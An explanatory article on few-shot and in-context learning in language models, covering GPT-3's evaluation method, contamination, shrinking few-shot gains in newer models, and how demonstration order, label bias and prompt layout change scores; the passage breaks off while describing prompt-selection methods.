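# Few-Shot Learning as a Test of Generalisation in Language Models

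## What a few-shot test is and what it could show

A few-shot test measures how well a language model does a task when given only a handful of worked examples. A language model is a program that has processed a very large body of text and can continue any passage a user gives it. The tester includes the examples in that passage, and the model itself does not change. Researchers at OpenAI brought the method into wide use with GPT-3, which has 175 billion adjustable numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports GPT-3's results on more than two dozen datasets, without further training on any of them.

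GPT-3's scores on many of these datasets were strong for their time and suggested that a model could learn new tasks from a few examples. But most of its training text came from the open web, where translations, quizzes and rated reviews are common, and a model trained on many examples of a task would also score well on it. The two explanations differ on generalisation, meaning how far an ability extends beyond the cases a system learned from.

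### One task under four conditions

A task, in this field, is a kind of problem with one rule linking inputs to answers, such as translating English words into French or labelling film reviews as positive or negative. An item is a single question within a task. A demonstration, also known as a shot or an exemplar, is a worked example that the tester puts in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The same item, the English word "bread", looks like this under three conditions:

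```
Zero-shot    Translate English to French.
             bread =>

One-shot     Translate English to French.
             cheese => fromage
             bread =>

Few-shot     Translate English to French.
             cheese => fromage
             apple => pomme
             milk => lait
             bread =>
```

The correct continuation is "pain" each time. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) it could read at once. They drew the demonstrations for each test item at random from the task's own training set, so the demonstrations and the question normally came from the same source.

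The fourth condition, fine-tuning, is the older practice. Engineers continue training the model on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning usually gave the best benchmark scores in 2020, but it needs a new dataset for every task. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn accidental regularities in that dataset, so that a human-level score exaggerates its skill at the underlying task. Brown and colleagues hoped that using only a few demonstrations would reduce this problem, and they thought one-shot and zero-shot tests were the fairest comparison with people, who often start work after a single example or a sentence of instruction.

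Few-shot gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score on the same items. If a model labels 60 of 100 reviews correctly from an instruction alone and 75 with eight demonstrations, the gain is 15 points. The gain shows that the demonstrations helped, but not how. Often they only show the model what form the answer should take. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a request for a table of 200-metre world records leaves open which columns the table should have. One sample table would show which columns to use without adding any knowledge about running.

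### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. After three lines that pair an English word with a French one, "pain" becomes a very probable continuation of "bread =>". For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the options instead of having it write an answer. On most tasks, they took the option with the highest probability per token.

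The model's weights stay fixed throughout a few-shot test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a deployed model therefore does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense, and most such models have no long-term memory that they can edit. In-context learning means doing a task from what is in the prompt, without changing the weights. Removing the demonstrations from the prompt removes their effect. Researchers commonly use "few-shot learning" and "in-context learning" interchangeably, as in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026). That paper's introduction still calls the conditions under which the ability arises "largely mysterious".

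How well a model responds to a zero-shot prompt depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text. If it reads only "Translate English to French", it may well continue with a second exercise, since many web pages with such a line are worksheets. Demonstrations help a base model partly because they turn the task into a pattern to continue. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with good responses. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) recounts an early result in which the instruction-tuned model FLAN, with 137 billion parameters (weights), beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of zero-shot evaluations.

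A reasoning model has learned to write out long working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one, R1-Zero, directly from a base model. The company used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, in this case correct answers in the required format. The model's responses grew longer during training.

These later models have made few-shot gain harder to interpret. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that giving strong models eight worked solutions before each question did not improve scores in most configurations, and concluded that the examples mainly fixed the format of the answer. The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. DeepSeek's researchers worried that worked solutions might hurt these models' performance, but *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found a benefit. A gain near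 zero can mean that the model could already do the task from the instruction alone, or that it could not use the demonstrations. The zero-shot score helps distinguish these cases, because a model that can already do the task scores well without examples.

### The older meaning of few-shot learning

Few-shot learning had an established meaning in machine learning before anyone applied the name to prompts. A system trains on many small tasks and then has to adapt quickly to a new one. Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, describe the usual form, N-way k-shot classification, in which each task has N classes and k labelled examples of each. A 5-way, 1-shot task therefore has five labelled examples. With Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, a system can practise on many groups of five characters and then be tested on five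 that appeared in none of them. The prior experience may be extensive, and *Meta-Learning* (2018) even defines few-shot learning by a system's experience with "very similar tasks" that have large training sets. The experimenter does guarantee that the test classes are new. *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (2023) explains that this rule is meant to measure the ability to learn rather than the ability to memorise.

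Brown and colleagues borrowed the name because the two procedures have a similar structure. An outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, and an inner loop adapts to one task. For language models, the outer loop is ordinary training on text, and the inner loop is reading the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still explains in-context learning in these terms. The guarantee that test tasks are new did not carry over, because nobody lists the tasks that occur in hundreds of billions of words of web text, so nobody can be certain that any were held back. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that, for zero-shot tests as well, one can almost never be sure that a benchmark task was absent from a language model's training data.

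### From recognition to learning from nothing

Brown and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised patterns from training, and they described a range of possibilities in their discussion of limitations. The film-review illustrations here are additions to their four cases.

1. The training data contains examples of the same task from the same source as the test. The model has read thousands of labelled reviews from the very website that supplied the test reviews.
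2. The model recognises a task it has met in a different format. It has seen reviews with star ratings, and the test asks for the words "positive" and "negative".
3. The model adapts a general skill to a particular style. It has answered many sorts of questions about passages of text, and the demonstrations show that these questions concern the reviewer's opinion and want a one-word answer.
4. The model learns a skill entirely from the prompt. The tester has invented a rule for sorting reviews that appears nowhere in the training data, and the demonstrations are the only guide to it.

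GPT-3's place on this range could differ from task to task. Its ability to translate French had to come from training, because a few dozen sentence pairs in a prompt don't contain enough French to translate new sentences. Brown and colleagues thought that unscrambling words and using made-up words were especially likely to be new skills. This was a judgement about plausibility, and anagrams are a weak example because people have long published them with solutions.

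"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also questions whether learning tasks from scratch is the only goal worth reaching. It notes that it is unclear how much people learn from scratch, and argues that a system that organises the varied tasks in its training text and picks out the right one on request would already be an advance. This is a fair defence of recognition as a useful ability, but it does not help someone predict how a model will do on a task that nobody has written about.

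Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two ends of the range more exact names. Task recognition is using the demonstrations to identify a task the model could already do. Task learning is getting from the demonstrations a rule the model did not already have. Write the demonstrations as inputs x₁ to xₖ with labels y₁ to yₖ, and the test item as x. When only recognition is at work, the model's probability for an answer y satisfies

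p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ}).

A model can make the same prediction whether its prompt pairs each input with its label or lists the inputs and labels without showing which go together. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment labelling, which the model can then do using what it already knew. In task learning, the model needs the pairs because they are its only source for the rule.

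The equation defines pure recognition precisely, but a model that doesn't satisfy it has not necessarily learned the task from scratch. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might match an unfamiliar pairing to some concept from its training, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. If a tester labels good reviews "7" and bad ones "3", the model has to learn from the prompt what the numbers mean, but it may already have learned to tell good reviews from bad in training.

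### What a good score could mean

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly after eight demonstrations. The score alone is compatible with very different histories.

| Source of the correct answers | What the training data held | What the score would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the items | The test reviews with their labels (item contamination) | Recall of particular answers |
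| The model knows the task | Other labelled reviews, but not the test reviews (task contamination) | Generalisation to new items of a familiar task |
| The model learned the rule from the prompt | No labelled examples of the task, only text that may have taught component skills | Generalisation to a new task |

Item contamination also covers test questions that were in the training data without their answers. This is a milder problem because a model cannot recall a label it never saw, though familiarity with the text may still help. More than one row can apply at once. A model may remember ten of the reviews, handle most of the rest as a familiar task, and learn from the demonstrations only to answer in one word.

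New items can also be more or less distant from old ones. Items are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or range than the examples the model trained on or received in the prompt. A model that has seen labelled film reviews and then gets reviews of kitchen appliances faces out-of-distribution items of the same task. Success on the appliance reviews is evidence of a more robust skill, but the model may still have seen thousands of labelled examples in training. The task can also change while the source stays the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives an example in which one task is to identify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and another is to identify digits from 5 to 9, using images from the same collection.

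A prompt can introduce something new without demonstrations. *CL-bench* (2026) distinguishes in-context learning, where examples show the pattern of a task, from what it calls context learning, where the prompt supplies new knowledge that the model must apply.

### Two ways of counting shots

"Few-shot" has two meanings in this literature. Brown and colleagues count the demonstrations in the prompt at test time. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, count every example of the task the model has ever seen, including those in its training data. By their definition, an evaluation is zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task, and few-shot if it has seen a small number.

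If a model's training data included 5,000 labelled film reviews and its prompt contains eight more, Brown and colleagues would call this an eight-shot test. Li and Flanigan would call it a 5,008-shot test and consider it a mistake to call it few-shot. They report evidence of task contamination and suggest in their subtitle that language models "may not be few-shot anymore". That suggestion and the statement that GPT-3 did a task from a few demonstrations can both be true of the same model and score. The disagreement is over how much can be learned from such a score about tasks that were not in the training data.

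Some newer work also uses "few-shot" in the wider sense, which includes training on the examples. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests whether language models can generalise to the number zero. Its "few-shot" examples are a few problems containing zero that the researchers add to the training set, so the model's weights change.

Anyone who runs the test can state the prompt count exactly. Li and Flanigan's count bears more directly on generalisation, but it usually can't be determined. OpenAI, for example, did not release the training data for its GPT-3 models. Even when the data is open, a search can miss examples, because the same labelled review may appear as a table row in one file and as a sentence in another.

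## Scores on standard benchmarks

The debate over few-shot learning began with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of items with known answers. Most have a training set, a small development set for trying out settings, and a test set for the final score. Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations for GPT-3 from the training sets, rather than training the model on them as such.

### The GPT-3 procedure

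The prompt for each test item held K random demonstrations, separated by one or two line breaks, followed by the item without its answer. Larger values of K tended to give better scores, but not always, so where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried a few values on the development set and used the best one for the test. K was 64 for TriviaQA but only 5 for QuAC, a set of conversations between a student and a teacher. A 64-shot score can therefore depend on more than the 64 labelled examples in the prompt, because the researchers also used the development items to choose K.

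For tasks with free-form answers, software compared GPT-3's answer with the reference answers. TriviaQA accepts many versions of an answer. For a question about who painted "Nude Descending a Staircase", it accepts "Duchamp", "Marcel Duchamp" and his pseudonym "R. Mutt".

On multiple-choice tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. A long option is at a disadvantage, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. On most tasks they corrected for this by scoring each option c, with n tokens, by its probability per token:

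score(c) = P(c | context)^(1/n)

Here the context is the demonstrations followed by the question. On three benchmarks of science and reading-comprehension questions, they instead divided by the option's unconditional probability, which is its probability after a generic cue with no question:

score(c) = P(c | context) / P(c | "Answer: ")

For example, the question "What do bees gather to make honey?" might have three options. The probabilities below are made up, and each word counts as one token.

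| Option | P after the question | P per token | P after "Answer: " alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nectar | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 2,000 |
| water | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 50 |
| flower petals | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | √0.05 ≈ 0.22 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |

The per-token rule picks "water", and the model gets the item wrong. "Water" is a common answer to many questions, so it starts with a high probability. Dividing by each answer's starting probability removes that advantage, and "nectar" wins because the question raised its probability the most. The model's probabilities are the same under both rules. Brown and colleagues used division on those three benchmarks because it improved GPT-3's scores on the development items.

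### The results in 2020

The table gives selected results for the largest GPT-3 model. The last column gives the best earlier score that Brown and colleagues found, usually from a fine-tuned model. Scores are percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier score |
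|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Answer short factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending to a text | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| WMT'16 | Translate Romanian into English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

The TriviaQA result attracted attention because a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents had held the previous record, while GPT-3 used only its weights and the prompt. These scores are now out of date, but the reasons for the gains still matter.

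On LAMBADA, the demonstrations mainly served to show that the answer was one word. The missing word always ends a sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Rewriting the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob", and giving several examples made the requirement clear. With only one example, the score was lower than the zero-shot score, which used a different format.

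The result is even clearer in translation, where one sentence pair nearly doubled GPT-3's score on Romanian and going from one pair to 64 added less than a point. As with French, the ability must have come from training, and the pair only showed which task to do and in what form. Part of the jump may be due to a change of wording, since the zero-shot prompt phrased the request as a question and the other prompts used only a sentence, an equals sign and its translation.

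Demonstrations did not raise the largest GPT-3 model above chance on WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%, and the model scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations. The GPT-3 models scored 0% zero-shot, presumably because their outputs did not count as valid answers. The few-shot gain for the largest model would therefore be nearly 50 points, even though it did no better than guessing.

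ANLI, in which the model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, gave similar results. The smaller models stayed at chance, about 33%, even with demonstrations. The largest did better only on the third of three rounds, where it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best earlier score. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, possibly because it processes text in one direction only.

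### Why larger models gained more

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The gain from few-shot prompting often grew with model size. Each cell below shows the zero-shot score, the few-shot score and the gain.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 → 7.0 (+2.8) | 1.8 → 5.5 (+3.7) | 42.7 → 22.0 (−20.7) |
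| 1.3 billion | 19.7 → 32.1 (+12.4) | 4.6 → 19.6 (+15.0) | 63.6 → 57.0 (−6.6) |
| 13 billion | 41.8 → 57.5 (+15.7) | 8.2 → 33.5 (+25.3) | 72.5 → 81.3 (+8.8) |
| 175 billion | 64.3 → 71.2 (+6.9) | 14.4 → 41.5 (+27.1) | 76.2 → 86.4 (+10.2) |

Brown and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. This is a natural inference. Large and small models received the same kind of demonstrations, so a model that improves more seems to have got more out of the prompt. They supported the claim with an average over 42 benchmarks, which they did not consider rigorous.

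The factual questions show why the growth could also come from recognition. One WebQuestions item asks which school Burne Hogarth established (the School of Visual Arts). Sixty-four questions and answers about other subjects cannot supply this fact. They can only show that the answer should be a short name. A larger model has stored more facts that it can give in that form, so the gain can grow from 3.7 to 27.1 points even if the larger model is no better at learning rules from examples. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested that this benchmark's questions, or the style of its answers, may have been unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let the model adapt.

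TriviaQA also provides an early example of the few-shot gain shrinking as models grow. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the zero-shot score rose by 22.5 points and the few-shot gain fell by more than half. The largest model seems to have needed less help to recognise what the questions required.

None of this excludes real learning on other tasks, and word unscrambling is better evidence on this point than trivia.

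### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the score changes as K increases. Brown and colleagues drew one for SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks that includes WiC. GPT-3's average score rose steadily up to 32 demonstrations per task, the most that would reliably fit in the prompt. With fewer than eight per task, it beat BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 needed far fewer task examples, but it had first been trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

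How the score changes as demonstrations are added is a clue to what the demonstrations do. If they only identify a familiar task, the score should rise quickly and then level off. If they supply the rule itself, further examples should keep helping for longer. *Seeing the Unseen*, a 2026 study of how well models detect illicit promotion, tested models with 0 to 128 demonstrations and found both patterns. With two categories, most models stopped improving at around 16 to 32 demonstrations. With many categories, scores were still rising at 128. This longer rise is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a handful of examples cannot cover every category, and some of the later ones may only be showing the model more of the possible answers.

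Models can now read far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, and researchers have extended the curves to hundreds of demonstrations. In its review of this work, *AdapShot* (2026) cites large improvements from hundreds of examples, with continued gains especially on tasks with many possible labels. But *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that going from a few examples to hundreds lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of difficult science questions, partly because the models made more mistakes with the answer format. The paper attributes the lack of benefit to the model often answering from what it learned in training, since a few worked problems cannot cover every type of question. On algebra tasks, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that scores levelled off at about 10 examples and mostly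 declined beyond 50.

A flat curve is more worrying when the model can't know the rule beforehand. When a model makes predictions from tables of data, the relation between the columns and the answer often differs from table to table, so the examples in the prompt should matter a great deal. Yet when *MachineLearningLM* (2025) raised the number of examples from 8 to 512, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini improved by only about 4.7% and its o3-mini by about 1.8%. A model with further training on this kind of problem improved by more than 15%, so training can apparently strengthen a model's ability to use many examples.

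### How few-shot scoring is used now

Few-shot prompts remain a standard way to test base models. Researchers usually fix the number of demonstrations in advance to test every model under the same conditions. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, compares small models using three demonstrations on 14 standard benchmarks and ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that test simple functions. Researchers run most of these tests with open-source programs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a widely used evaluation harness that runs many benchmarks in a common format and lets users set the number of demonstrations.

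Whether a new method appears to work can depend on the number of shots. *LogicDiff* (2026) describes a technique for improving LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the technique raised the zero-shot score from 22.0% to 60.7%. On LLaDA's official GSM8K test, which uses eight worked solutions, the unmodified model scored 70.0% and the technique gave no improvement. The eight-shot test also allowed answers twice as long, so the worked solutions may not account for the whole difference between 22% and 70%.

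### The shrinking gain

More capable models now gain little from demonstrations on many benchmarks. The clearest figures come from *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which compared zero-shot prompts with four-demonstration prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning (gains calculated before rounding).

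| Task | GPT-5.2, zero → four shots | Qwen3-8B, zero → four shots |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 87.8 → 88.6 (+0.8) | 78.5 → 86.0 (+7.5) |
| Type of a question | 93.0 → 93.6 (+0.6) | 80.2 → 77.2 (−3.0) |
| Sentiment of a film review | 94.5 → 96.0 (+1.5) | 92.1 → 93.8 (+1.7) |
| Irony in a tweet | 85.4 → 86.7 (+1.4) | 49.1 → 61.7 (+12.6) |
| Sarcasm in a tweet | 82.8 → 83.9 (+1.1) | 32.1 → 43.9 (+11.9) |

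When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, four examples raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1.0 to 3.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by up to 13.6. Qwen3-8B gained most on the tasks where it started worst. Its zero-shot score on sarcasm was 32.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it must have favoured the wrong label. The four examples may have helped mainly by correcting this bias, though its score stayed below 50%.

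The gains from demonstrations have also declined on other kinds of task, though unevenly. In tests of code writing, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found double-digit average gains for the older GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but small or negative ones for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5, which is newer than GPT-3.5, still gained a lot, so release date alone does not predict the effect. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompts consistently worsened the performance of its reasoning model R1, a finding cited in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026).

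Some of the older gains came from faulty scoring. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* traced a fault in the software that researchers commonly used for GSM8K. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, but the software took the last number in the output as the answer, so a model that boxed the right answer and then mentioned another number got no credit. Worked examples ending in "So the answer is..." led models to write answers that the software could read, so few-shot prompts seemed to improve their arithmetic. Once the researchers corrected the software, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones. But Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and a recent Llama model with only one billion parameters still did significantly better with worked examples.

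The choice of zero-shot baseline matters just as much. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on 200 news articles with 0 to 8 demonstrations, using macro-F1, an accuracy-like measure that gives each category equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.5 to 86.5 with a single example. But Guo and colleagues, who used a different prompt and allowed longer answers, recorded a zero-shot score of 80.9 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same news benchmark. Measured from that score, most of the gain disappears. Dwivedi and Soni's prompt, or their way of reading the answers, probably hid much of what the model could do.

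Dwivedi and Soni also found that demonstrations can lower scores. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, scored 90.7 zero-shot, 63.5 with two examples and 78.5 with five. With 200 articles, chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points, but not a fall of 27.

### When the zero-shot score is already high

A model's possible gain from demonstrations is limited by its error rate without them. GPT-5.2 misjudged only 5.5% of film reviews without examples, so it could have gained at most 5.5 points. Four demonstrations removed about a quarter of those errors. Qwen3-8B gained 12.6 points on irony, which is also about a quarter of its errors. By this measure the demonstrations helped both models about equally, although the GPT-5.2 figure depends on only about 13 of the 872 reviews.

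A gain near zero can also hide large changes, so it doesn't show that a model ignored the examples. On GSM8K, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors zero-shot and 182 with eight worked solutions, out of 1,319 problems. Only 91 of the errors were the same, so the examples turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones.

The more basic difficulty is that a model with a high zero-shot score has little left to learn from the demonstrations. If it can already recognise positive film reviews, still recognising them after four examples does not show an ability to learn. Its small gain is therefore no evidence of whether it would learn an unfamiliar rule.

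*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* suggests that recent models score highly zero-shot because they have seen so many worked solutions during training that they no longer need any in the prompt. If so, a zero-shot score on such a task is a many-shot score by Li and Flanigan's way of counting, which includes examples in the training data. Training on instructions similarly teaches a model to follow a format, which GPT-3 often needed demonstrations to do.

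Few-shot gain is most informative when the zero-shot score is low because the model lacks the rule. Suppose a tester sorts film reviews by a newly invented rule, such as whether the second sentence contains a colour, and labels the two groups only "A" and "B". A model given no examples can only guess. If it scored 90% after 20 demonstrations, the improvement would have to come from the prompt, although the model would still rely on training to know what a sentence and a colour are.

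## How the test procedure changes the score

Before running a few-shot test, the tester has to decide which demonstrations to use, what order to put them in and how to lay out the prompt. Each choice can change the score even though the task stays the same. Researchers have measured these effects by keeping the model and the test items fixed and varying one choice at a time.

### The order of the demonstrations

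In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used two positive and two negative sentences from film reviews as the examples in a prompt. They tested all 24 possible orders on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on a version about half that size. There was also almost no correlation between how the 24 orders ranked on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 (rank correlation 0.05).

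On some tasks, larger models' scores varied less. For film reviews, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average score) was 10.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 0.6 for the largest GPT-3. But for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest GPT-3 still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding demonstrations raised scores but didn't reliably reduce the variation.

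A model that has worked out a rule from four examples should apply the same rule whatever order they appear in. Large changes in the score when the examples are reordered therefore suggest that something other than the rule is affecting the answers. Lu and colleagues found that with most of the failing prompts, the model gave far too many items the same label.

They used this fact to choose good orders without any extra labelled data. The model wrote artificial reviews and then labelled them under each of the 24 orders. The researchers kept the four orders with the most evenly spread labels, measured by entropy:

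H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of artificial reviews that received label v. The entropy is 0.33 if 90% of them are labelled positive and 0.69 if the labels are evenly split. Across eleven classification tasks, this method improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the starting score. It suits tests in which the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the real reviews were positive, an even split would be a sign of error.

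### Bias towards certain labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that changing only the order of four film reviews in the prompt moved the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. With two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) showed that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that were common in the training text. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. On DBPedia, which has 14 equally common categories of encyclopaedia entry, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A single demonstration could also lower accuracy, because the model tended to repeat the demonstration's label. The 2.7-billion-parameter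 model's score on DBPedia fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% one-shot.

A model biased towards one answer may still be able to do the task. With one prompt, GPT-3 mislabelled many negative reviews because it gave them a probability of being positive above 50%. With a cut-off of 68%, it would have labelled 94% of the reviews correctly.

Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the test item with a meaningless one such as "N/A". The tester then divides each label's probability by the probability it received for the meaningless item:

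score(y) = P(y | demonstrations, item) / P(y | demonstrations, "N/A")

In their example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and therefore 38.2% negative. If it then rates a real review 58% positive and 42% negative, the scores are 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. Brown and colleagues similarly divide by an option's unconditional probability, but here the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the correction also covers the bias they introduce.

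The correction changed the few-shot gain as well as the scores. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with eight-shot scores averaged over five random sets of demonstrations.

| Task | Uncorrected, zero → eight shots | Corrected, zero → eight shots |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article (AG News) | 43.9 → 79.1 (+35.2) | 73.9 → 84.3 (+10.4) |
| Type of encyclopaedia entry (DBPedia) | 22.0 → 82.3 (+60.3) | 59.7 → 86.9 (+27.2) |
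| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 71.6 → 95.6 (+24.0) | 75.8 → 95.3 (+19.5) |
| Whether one text implies another (CB) | 30.4 → 59.6 (+29.2) | 48.2 → 65.0 (+16.8) |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 57.8 → 66.2 (+8.4) | 57.8 → 65.5 (+7.7) |
| Type of a question (TREC) | 47.4 → 45.6 (−1.8) | 57.4 → 66.9 (+9.5) |

On news topics, correcting for GPT-3's preference for certain labels removed more than two-thirds of the gain from demonstrations. GPT-3 could already sort many of the articles without examples, and much of the demonstrations' benefit came from offsetting that preference. On question types, the correction turned a small loss into a gain, probably because the eight demonstrations had added another bias.

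The same bias may help explain why Llama 3.3 70B did so much worse on Dwivedi and Soni's news articles after two demonstrations. Two examples cannot show every news category, and the model may have favoured the categories it saw.

### Layout and wording

Even punctuation can matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only features such as capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. They left the instruction, the demonstrations and their order alone. Two prompts might differ like this:

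```
Passage: The plot drags.
Answer:

PASSAGE The plot drags. || ANSWER
```

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five demonstrations, and recorded the spread, the best score minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76. For GPT-3.5, a search of 320 layouts found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning.

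Layout also affected comparisons between models. When either the 13-billion- or 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model led by at least two points with one layout, the other led by at least two points with a different layout about 14% of the time. In three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so testing on more items would not have settled which model was better. A layout that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison fair.

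Changes in wording have similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier test of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

### Choosing a prompt with hidden data

Since prompts differ so much, testers naturally try several and keep the best. Like Brown and colleagues' choice of K, this takes labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this tuned few-shot learning and argue that it is not really few-shot. If a tester uses 500 labelled examples to choose a prompt that contains five, the test involves 505 examples, and the fair comparison is with a model trained on all of them.

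Choosing one prompt out of 12 gives the model at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information about the task, far less than it could get from training on 500 examples. But someone with only five labelled examples could not have found that prompt, so the published score is a poor guide to the score they should expect.

Perez and colleagues tested models when the tester has only the few examples, a setting they call true few-shot learning. They tried two standard rules for choosing a prompt. Both measure how well the model predicts some of the examples after seeing others. The measure is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, which is 0.22 if that probability is 80% and 1.61 if it is 20%. Counting right answers instead would produce many ties with only five examples.

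Cross-validation holds out each example in turn and has the model predict its label after seeing all the others. For a prompt A and N examples:

CV(A) = −(1/N) Σₖ log p(yₖ | xₖ, A, all other examples)

Minimum description length has the model predict each example after seeing only the earlier ones:

MDL(A) = −(1/N) Σₖ log p(yₖ | xₖ, A, examples 1 to k−1)

So with five examples, the model predicts the first label after seeing no examples, the second after seeing one, and so on. The name comes from data compression. The better a model predicts the labels, the fewer bits it takes to store them, and a method that compresses labels well should also generalise well. Both rules select the candidate with the lowest value. Perez and colleagues averaged the values over all 120 orders of the five examples, so that the choice would not depend on a lucky order.

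The main test was LAMA, a collection of facts in 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Each relation had an average of about 12 prompts to choose from, which stated it in different ways, for example "The birthplace of Dante was". The study tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters.

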